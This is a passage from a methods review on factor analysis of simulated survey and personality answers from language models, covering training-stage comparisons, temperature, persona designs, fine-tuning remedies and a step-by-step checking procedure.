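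*The Assistant Axis* compared three tuned models from different developers and found that the roles' positions on the largest component correlated above 0.92 between every pair. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same component, though someone who had seen only the tuned versions might have attributed it to tuning.

Pretraining text also contains the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised items from four common inventories, knew how to score them and could choose answers to reach a target score. It found contamination in most of the models. A model that has learned which items belong together and which are reverse-scored could reproduce the published factors without having the matching dispositions. Rewriting the items would make this harder.

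The same caution applies to over-coherence in persona studies. Suchecki and Florès, for example, say their data do not show that tuning causes it.

### A test at every training stage

A much stronger test would extend the matched comparison of a base and a tuned model to every stage of training. It needs a model with public checkpoints, which are saved copies from each stage, such as the Olmo 3 models in which Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity. The test would have five steps:

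1. Take the base model and the checkpoints after instruction tuning, after preference tuning and after any further reinforcement learning.
2. Give each checkpoint the same several hundred personas and the same items, in separate calls with the same prompt. Half of the items should be reverse-worded, and people should rate in advance how desirable each answer is.
3. Estimate the persona-driven variance and the sampling noise separately at each checkpoint.
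4. Fit one factor model to the persona-driven covariances from all the checkpoints, and test whether the loadings can be equal.
5. Repeat the procedure with new personas, and add tasks that measure behaviour directly.

If the option probabilities aren't available for the third step, repeated answers will do. With n answers per persona and item,

persona-driven variance = variance of the persona averages − noise variance / n

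Suppose each persona gives ten answers, the personas' average answers have a variance of 0.25, and repeated answers from one persona have a variance of 0.50. The variation between repeated answers contributes 0.50 / 10, or 0.05, to the variance of the averages. The variance due to differences between personas is then 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.20.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a similar split. It gave GPT-4o the same 100 personas before and after further training, with ten answers per item, and measured how much ratings differed between personas separately from how stable they were for one persona. After training on insecure examples, measured differences between personas rose by 88% on a Big Five questionnaire, and stability fell by 77%. The share of ratings at either end of the scale also rose from 30% to 60%. Larger differences between personas can therefore come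 partly from more extreme use of the scale, which the analyst should check before interpreting a stronger factor.

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Source of the factor | Base model | Later checkpoints | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disposition or ability | Present or absent | Could change at any stage | Factor scores predict behaviour on other tasks |
| Desirable answers learned in tuning | Weak or absent | Loadings move towards the items' rated desirability | The loadings keep this pattern with new personas |
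| Response habit | Present or absent | Could change at any stage | Raw answers to ordinary and reverse-worded items rise together |
| Stereotypes from pretraining | Present | Loadings stay equal, though the factor's variance may change | Loadings change with the facts in the personas |

If the loadings stayed equal after tuning but the factor variance grew, tuning would have strengthened a structure the base model already had. The slopes for Qwen 14B could reflect such a change, but a slope can't show whether the loadings stayed equal.

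A factor missing from the base model is harder to interpret, because the base model may not have followed the personas and base models' trait scores have mostly been unreliable. One remedy is to tune the base model lightly on tasks unrelated to personality or opinions until it answers in the right format. If the factor then appears, the light tuning probably revealed it rather than created it.

A change after preference tuning doesn't by itself show what in the preference data caused it. To test the desirability explanation, a researcher could run preference tuning twice from the same checkpoint, once with the usual data and once without the comparisons that reward flattering answers. If the explanation is right, only the first run should strengthen the factor.

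*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to using tests of equal loadings to judge language models, because even groups of people often fail them. The objection is weaker when the test compares one model before and after tuning, since the personas and items stay the same. But with enough personas, even a trivial difference in loadings can be statistically significant. The analyst therefore needs a benchmark for the size of the difference, such as the change after further training on ordinary text.

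### How close published studies come

No published study appears to combine all of these steps. Hsu and colleagues come closest, using matched models, identical personas and items, and separate calls. They compared only base and finished models, so they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning. Their main analysis took the most likely option as the answer. They also did not separate persona-driven variance from sampling noise or test whether loadings were equal.

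*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares Olmo 3 checkpoints stage by stage, but it studies emotion concepts rather than personality factors. With its limit of 2,048 tokens, 32% of the responses from one instruction-tuned reasoning checkpoint ended before the model had finished reasoning, compared with 2% after preference tuning. In a factor analysis, such different rates of missing answers could look like a change in factor structure.

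None of these comparisons uses ability tests. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes exploratory factor analysis as future work, but for models' personalities rather than their abilities.

The closest data on abilities come from *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), which gave models the same benchmark questions with and without personas. The benchmarks included knowledge questions from GPQA and MMLU and maths problems from GSM8K. The study compares accuracy, which can show whether a persona helps or hurts but not whether success on one question correlates with success on another. A test of ability across training stages would need those correlations at every checkpoint, as well as prompts that reliably make the model more or less able. Generic proficiency personas mostly failed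 to do this.

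## Restoring variation and checking the data

A remedy for narrow answers helps a factor analysis only if it makes rows differ in ways that several items share. If it only adds noise, each item's distribution looks more like human data, but the correlations between items get weaker.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy. In the earlier 60/40 example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the tuned model's favoured answer from 99.6% to about 94%. But with a single prompt and separate calls, this extra variation still can't produce a factor.

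With personas, the effect is more complicated. Take the earlier example in which raters favour answer A for outgoing and quiet personas alike:

| | Answer A, outgoing and quiet personas | Item variance | Correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| After tuning, temperature 1 | 99.7% and 98.5% | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| After tuning, temperature 2 | 95% and 89% | 0.07 | 0.012 |
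| After tuning, temperature 10 | 64% and 60% | 0.24 | 0.002 |

Tuning added 5 to the log-odds of A for every persona. Temperature divides the total log-odds, so it can't subtract that 5. A moderate increase in temperature makes the differences between personas slightly more visible, because the probabilities of A are no longer so close to 100%, but a larger increase shrinks those differences too. No temperature raises the correlation above about 0.012. An analyst who checked only the item variances at a temperature of 10 would wrongly think the problem was solved.

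If raters instead favour the answer that fits the persona, the correlation after tuning is 0.99, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.81. At that temperature the model still follows its personas too closely and also answers less consistently, so the lower correlation does not mean that over-coherence has been corrected.

### Personas with stable differences

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured this trade-off with three American political surveys. The first had 622 respondents and 14 items on five policy areas, the second had 856 respondents and 12 items on social issues, and the third had 1,284 respondents and 5 items on federal spending. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B answered all three surveys as personas with a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. GPT-6.1-Sol answered the first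 survey.

The answers were more coherent than people's in every case. Answers to unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on both measures, but its results aren't strictly comparable because it answered all the items in one call.

Bang and colleagues then tried the usual remedies and recorded how consistently each persona answered. Their reliability measure is

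reliability = variance of the persona averages / (variance of the persona averages + noise variance)

which they divide by the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. The table shows Qwen's results on the policy survey. In every row except the first, the researchers adjusted the mix of answers to match human percentages within each party. *Correlation error* measures how far the simulated correlations are from the human ones.

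| | Correlation error | Reliability, relative to people | Correlations across issues, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Profile, instruction to avoid stereotypes | 1.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Profile and life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Profile, very low temperature | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
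| Life story, very low temperature | 2.29 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

A higher temperature, the instruction and the life stories all reduce the correlation error, but they do so by making each persona answer more randomly. When the researchers lowered the temperature until the personas were about as consistent as people, the correlations became much too strong again. On Gemma, whose answers were already consistent, temperature had little effect on reliability or error.

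Prompting alone also failed in the Lithuanian employee survey. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that neither an explicit instruction against bias nor examples of real employees' answers closed the gap to human data.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas* (LPP) add differences that stay the same across all of a persona's answers. Along with the profile, the prompt contains three kinds of randomly drawn traits:

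- Political engagement is high, medium or low.
- Each of six values, such as tradition or personal success, is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important.
- On each issue, the persona may be more liberal or more conservative than others who share its general politics. Highly engaged personas have no such deviations, and disengaged ones have many.

The link to engagement comes from research on public opinion, which finds consistent ideologies mainly among people who follow politics closely. After the model answers, the researchers sharpen its probabilities as a temperature of 0.15 would, then adjust the mix of answers to match published percentages. The personas contain no individual's answers, but the researchers used respondents from one survey to choose the settings.

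Comparing the methods at equal reliability is fairest, because then noise can't give any of them an advantage. The next table gives the correlation error when each method is 90% as reliable as people. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Survey and model | A second human sample | LPP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
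| Social issues, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Social issues, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six rows, though its lead in the last one is uncertain. It also reduced false changes of opinion. People who answered the policy items twice, ten days apart, switched sides on 8.1% of them. Qwen's LPP personas switched on 7.4%, compared with 15% to 18% for its personas under the other remedies.

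The method worked less well with GPT-6.1-Sol. It beat the alternatives when the researchers adjusted answers to overall percentages, but not when they adjusted them within each party (an error of 2.22 against 1.91). When a deviation was stated for one issue, GPT applied it to every item on that issue, so correlations within an issue were about twice the human level.

LPP has limited benefit for factor analysis. Only the items about taxes share a deviation on taxes, so it can strengthen a tax factor but can't connect taxes to climate policy. For a factor that spans issues, this deviation is unique variance, though it is stable. LPP therefore mainly weakens an exaggerated general factor. The six values could add common variance across issues, but they lowered the correlation error on Qwen and raised it on Gemma. Bang and colleagues didn't fit a factor model or test questionnaires outside politics.

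### Finding only what the researcher inserted

Writing traits into persona prompts makes factor analysis circular. If a researcher samples a sociability level for each persona and includes it in the prompt, the analysis should find a sociability factor in any model that follows the prompt. This factor shows that the model can portray sociable people, but not whether the model itself has that trait.

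Bang and colleagues ran two controls to measure how much of the structure comes from the insertion. In one, they left the traits out of the prompt and used the drawn issue deviations to shift the answer probabilities directly. On Qwen's policy answers, at 90% of human reliability, this lowered the correlation error from 2.51 to 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65. Simple arithmetic could therefore reproduce most of the improvement from putting the traits in the prompt. On Gemma, the same arithmetic barely lowered the error (2.46, against 1.70 for the full method), so the improvement there depended on how the model used the traits.

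In the other control, the prompt stated deviations for only three of the five policy areas, and the improvement didn't extend to the other two. On Qwen, correlations between those two areas and the rest were 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 times for personas without inserted traits and 1.21 times when the prompt covered all five areas.

This matters a great deal for claims about the model's own traits, though not much for simulating a public, which is what LPP is for. For claims about the model, the informative part of the data is whatever the researcher did not insert. For example, a researcher could draw diligence and calmness independently, making them uncorrelated across personas. If the two factors then correlate at 0.5 in the answers, the model added the connection. Running this test before and after tuning would show whether tuning changes the correlation.

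### Changing the training

Training remedies act on the model itself, but most of the evidence for them concerns the variety of outputs.

Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term a separate weight, α, and call their method *soft preference learning*. At the optimum, α/β acts like a temperature applied to the whole response instead of to each token, which is an advantage for long text. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with soft preference learning, then asked for short stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, some of the DPO model's text broke down into strings of non-words. Soft preference learning with α/β at 2 increased variety about as much, with much less damage to the text. It also improved results on difficult maths problems when the model had many attempts, and made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy more closely.

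None of these tests measured correlations between items. When the answer to an item is a single token, a temperature on the whole response is the same as an ordinary temperature. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the theory gives the last row of the temperature table, where item variance is almost fully restored but the correlation is 0.002. If raters favour the answer that fits the persona, the correlation is 0.08, only half its value before tuning. The method might do more when a model writes a whole questionnaire in one response, but that is untested. More varied attempts at separate maths problems don't create an ability factor either.

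Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start earlier, during pretraining, by adding short tags that describe a document's content, such as its topic, location and characters. During instruction tuning, the model learns to write responses that fit the tags but isn't trained to choose them, so its choices should stay as varied as the base model's. When the finished model answers a prompt, it samples tags and then writes a response that fits them.

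In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was about the same. But the method requires pretraining a new model with tags. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left diversity close to that of ordinary tuning. The experiments did not include preference tuning or questionnaires.

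The effect on factor analysis would depend on how often the model samples the tags. If it sampled one set per respondent and kept it in context for every item, the tags could add common variance, much like a persona. If it sampled a new set for each item, they would add only noise.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that further training on human survey answers can correct both too little and too much variety. It measures variety as a ratio: the probability that two independent model answers to the same question match, divided by the probability that the answers of two people in the same demographic group match. In the 60/40 example, two model answers match 52% of the time before preference tuning and 99% afterwards. If people also split 60/40, the ratio after tuning would be 1.9.

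Before this training, three of the four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across three large surveys. With more than about 3,000 training answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model's ratio further from the human level. One model that started close to that level rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

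This success doesn't carry over to correlations. Suppose half of a demographic group agrees with two statements and the other half disagrees with both. Within the group, responses to the two statements have a correlation of 1. A perfectly trained model would agree with each statement half of the time, but if it answers them in separate calls, the correlation is 0, because the training has turned stable differences between people into random variation.

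Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested correlations between survey answers in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They compared persona prompts for the model phi-3 with OpinionGPT, which has a separate fine-tuned add-on for each demographic group, trained on what members of that group wrote on Reddit. Both answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey as ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, with 500 answers per question. Fine-tuning better matched the mix of human answers to each question. Persona prompts matched the human correlations slightly better, though neither method came close.

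This is a useful warning, but it tests factor structure within one model only indirectly. Each correlation is calculated across ten group averages, so chance alone would typically produce values around 0.33 in either direction. Each fine-tuned group also comes from a different set of parameters. Nobody seems to have tested whether fine-tuning on records that keep all of one person's answers together restores a human-like factor structure in a tuned model.

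### Answer probabilities instead of sampled answers

Researchers can also skip sampling, as with the decision models, and compute each persona's average answer from the model's probabilities. This removes sampling noise, but it can also make a trivial difference look like a strong factor. If half of the personas average 3.01 on each of two items and the other half average 2.99, the averages correlate at 1. Sampled answers with a noise variance of 0.5 would correlate at 0.0002. Anyone who factor-analyses averages should therefore report how far apart the personas are in scale points, and shouldn't compare the loadings or alpha with those from people's single answers.

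An average also hides the shape of the distribution. A persona that always answers 3 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Because the probabilities describe one item at a time, they don't show how an earlier answer would have changed a later one.

The probabilities may not match what the model would write, either. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested put 10% to 15% of their probability on text other than the answer options, and two put more than 30% there. Bang and colleagues found only about 0.3% in their tests. If a model reasons before answering, its probabilities also depend on the reasoning it produces in that run, so the researcher has to average over several runs. Schwager and colleagues turned reasoning off.

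### Prompt changes that should make no difference

Schwager and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the persona. They tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a short questionnaire on dark traits. They used five versions of the task instruction, each persona's description, each item and the option labels (such as 1–5 or A–E). The versions were meant to be equivalent. With five different personas, this gave 3,125 prompts per item.

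The *Wasserstein distance* between two sets of answer probabilities is the probability that has to move multiplied by the number of scale points it has to travel. Moving half of the probability by one point gives a distance of 0.5. By this measure, two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona and the same Big Five item were on average 0.50 to 1.05 points apart, depending on the model. In most models, changes to the instruction and the option labels moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

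They also calculated

artefact share = variation explained by the four wording and format changes / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

If the persona explains 15% of the variation and the other four parts together explain 15%, the share of those four parts is 50%. Their share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. On those items, changes that shouldn't matter had more influence than changing the persona.

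The size of the problem depends on the choice of personas. The study used only five, and their descriptions of hobbies and habits may contain little information about Big Five traits. More strongly contrasting personas would lower the share. The study also had no human comparison, and larger models may be less sensitive. It didn't calculate correlations between items, so its results don't show how many of these effects would form a factor.

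Still, the effects are large enough that they could create a factor if the format differs between personas. The analyst can avoid this by giving every persona the same set of prompt versions and averaging over them. The analyst should also fit the factor model separately for each version, because the loadings may depend on the wording even when it is the same for every persona.

### A checking procedure

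The order of the checks matters because software will often report a number of factors for data that should have failed a simpler test.

1. **Count the distinct response records.** If 400 rows contain only 12 different sets of answers, the rows are mostly copies. Then count the distinct personas, including near-copies with the sentences rearranged. Extra answers from the same persona make its average more precise, but they don't add another respondent.

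2. **List the constant and near-constant items.** These can appear even with varied personas. In the study by Bang and colleagues, every Gemma persona with the instruction to avoid stereotypes gave the same answer on whether an atheist should be allowed to teach. For near-constant items, repeat the analysis without the few most unusual rows. A factor that disappears came from those rows.

3. **Split the variance into four parts.** Ask each item several times per persona and describe each answer as

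   answer = overall average + persona + item + persona × item + noise

The persona part is how high a persona's answers are in general, after the analyst flips reverse-worded items. The item part is how high an item's answers are in general, and it has no effect on correlations. The persona × item part is a persona's stable tendency to answer some items above its general level and others below it. Noise is the variation between repeats.

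The persona part equals the average covariance between items, so it mainly reflects a general factor. Separate factors show up partly in the interaction. In the five-row table near the start, the two sociability items have a covariance of 2.0, the two orderliness items have a covariance of 1.5, and the other four pairs have zero, so the persona part is 0.58. A small persona part therefore doesn't rule out factors. But if both the persona part and the interaction are close to zero, there is almost no variation between personas to analyse.

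4. **Check factorability.** Run Bartlett's test and the KMO on the persona averages, with the number of personas as the sample size, and look for near-duplicate items. A failed KMO shouldn't end the investigation, since one overwhelming factor with near-duplicate items can also cause it.

5. **Choose the number of factors by *parallel analysis*.** Shuffle each item's answers among the personas, which removes every correlation but keeps each item's mix of answers. Calculate the eigenvalues, repeat this several hundred times, and keep only the factors whose real eigenvalues are larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones in the same position. For 60 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.5 with 1,250 independent respondents but about 4.4 with 50. Treating 25 answers from each of 50 personas as 1,250 respondents would therefore make chance patterns look like factors.

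Over-coherence can cause the opposite error, in which a real factor is missed. In the typical model in the Lithuanian survey, the first direction accounted for 49% of the variance in 68 items, which left an average eigenvalue of 0.52 for the other directions. With 100 personas, the first few eigenvalues expected by chance are around 3, so a real second factor could easily fall below the threshold. A test for a second factor should use comparison data that include the first.

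6. **Compare the solution with chance and with a simple generator.** The permutation test and the Gaussian copula serve this purpose when human data are available. An even simpler generator draws each answer from the published percentages for the persona's party. On the policy survey, its correlation error was 1.97, while Gemma with ordinary profiles had an error of 2.64 after the same adjustment of the answer mix. The language model's excessive correlations were further from the human pattern than this generator's, which had none within a party. It is also worth testing whether an algorithm can tell the simulated records from human ones. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a simple classifier separated every model's answers from people's almost perfectly in the typical case.

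7. **Repeat the analysis on new personas.** Fix the number of factors and the loadings first, then test them on personas that played no part in choosing them. If the personas contain random traits, draw those again too. Bang and colleagues did this six times for Qwen on the policy survey, and the correlation error stayed between 1.60 and 1.76. They also reworded the questions, which made every type of persona less reliable. For a factor solution, the new set should vary different facts about people as well, because a factor that depends on one fact in the original descriptions could survive any number of new personas built from the same template.
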